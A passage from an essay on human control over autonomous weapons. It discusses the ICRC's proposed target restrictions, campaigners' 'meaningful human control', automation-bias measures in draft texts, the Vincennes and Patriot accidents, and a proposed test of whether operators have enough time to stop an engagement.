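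Some flexibility makes engineering sense, since a switch in a gun's firing circuit would not work for a missile already in flight. But if the form of control is left entirely to states, almost anything can count as control. If the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right, even choosing a petrol station as the Russian drone's destination would count as human control. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches and interpretations could weaken the way international law is applied. An instrument could let the method vary but specify the result, for example by requiring that a person can stop any engagement that lasts longer than a stated time.

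The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses more on what a weapon may attack than on who can interrupt it. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles, and not civilian objects that become targets through their use. The ICRC also wanted states not to narrow the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon.

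Restricting automatic fire to objects that are military by nature has a practical advantage, because it doesn't depend on an operator noticing a mistake within seconds. The restriction would allow Phalanx to shoot at missiles automatically. It would rule out the drones near Bakhmut, as described, because they searched for people, and the attack on a petrol station, which isn't military by nature. But the restriction works only as well as the weapon recognises its targets. A gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile breaks the rule without anyone choosing to, so the crew still needs a veto.

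Campaigners call a sufficient degree of control "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that people can't meaningfully control, as well as on those that target people. The phrase is hard to test because it has no agreed definition, but the argument behind it is that a veto alone doesn't give a person control. Bode and Watts's conditions are one way to specify what else is needed. The operator must understand how the system chooses, know the situation and be able to question the choice.

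The accidents support this argument. The captain of Vincennes and the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado could have held fire, so an inspector who asked only whether a person could stop the shot would have approved both weapons.

The December text says that states should provide understandable interfaces and training, and take measures against automation bias. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked for the removal of a phrase that separated such measures from states' legal obligations, because it wanted the text to become a binding instrument (*Box IV*, 2026). The American directive also requires clear feedback on the weapon's status, which would have helped the tactical director who ordered the launchers to "ready" without knowing that one would fire.

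Neither text requires that operators have enough time and an independent source of information. The Geneva text uses "timely" and the Washington text uses "before unacceptable levels of damage", so designers decide how many seconds operators get. A reviewer could ask for the time budget for the slowest aircraft the weapon might wrongly engage, and for a demonstration in which the recogniser misidentifies a target and a trained crew must detect the error in time to stop the engagement. A weapon that failed the demonstration could still enter service against missiles in open sea, under limits on area and target speed, but its owner could no longer count the stop button as human control over other things it might hit.
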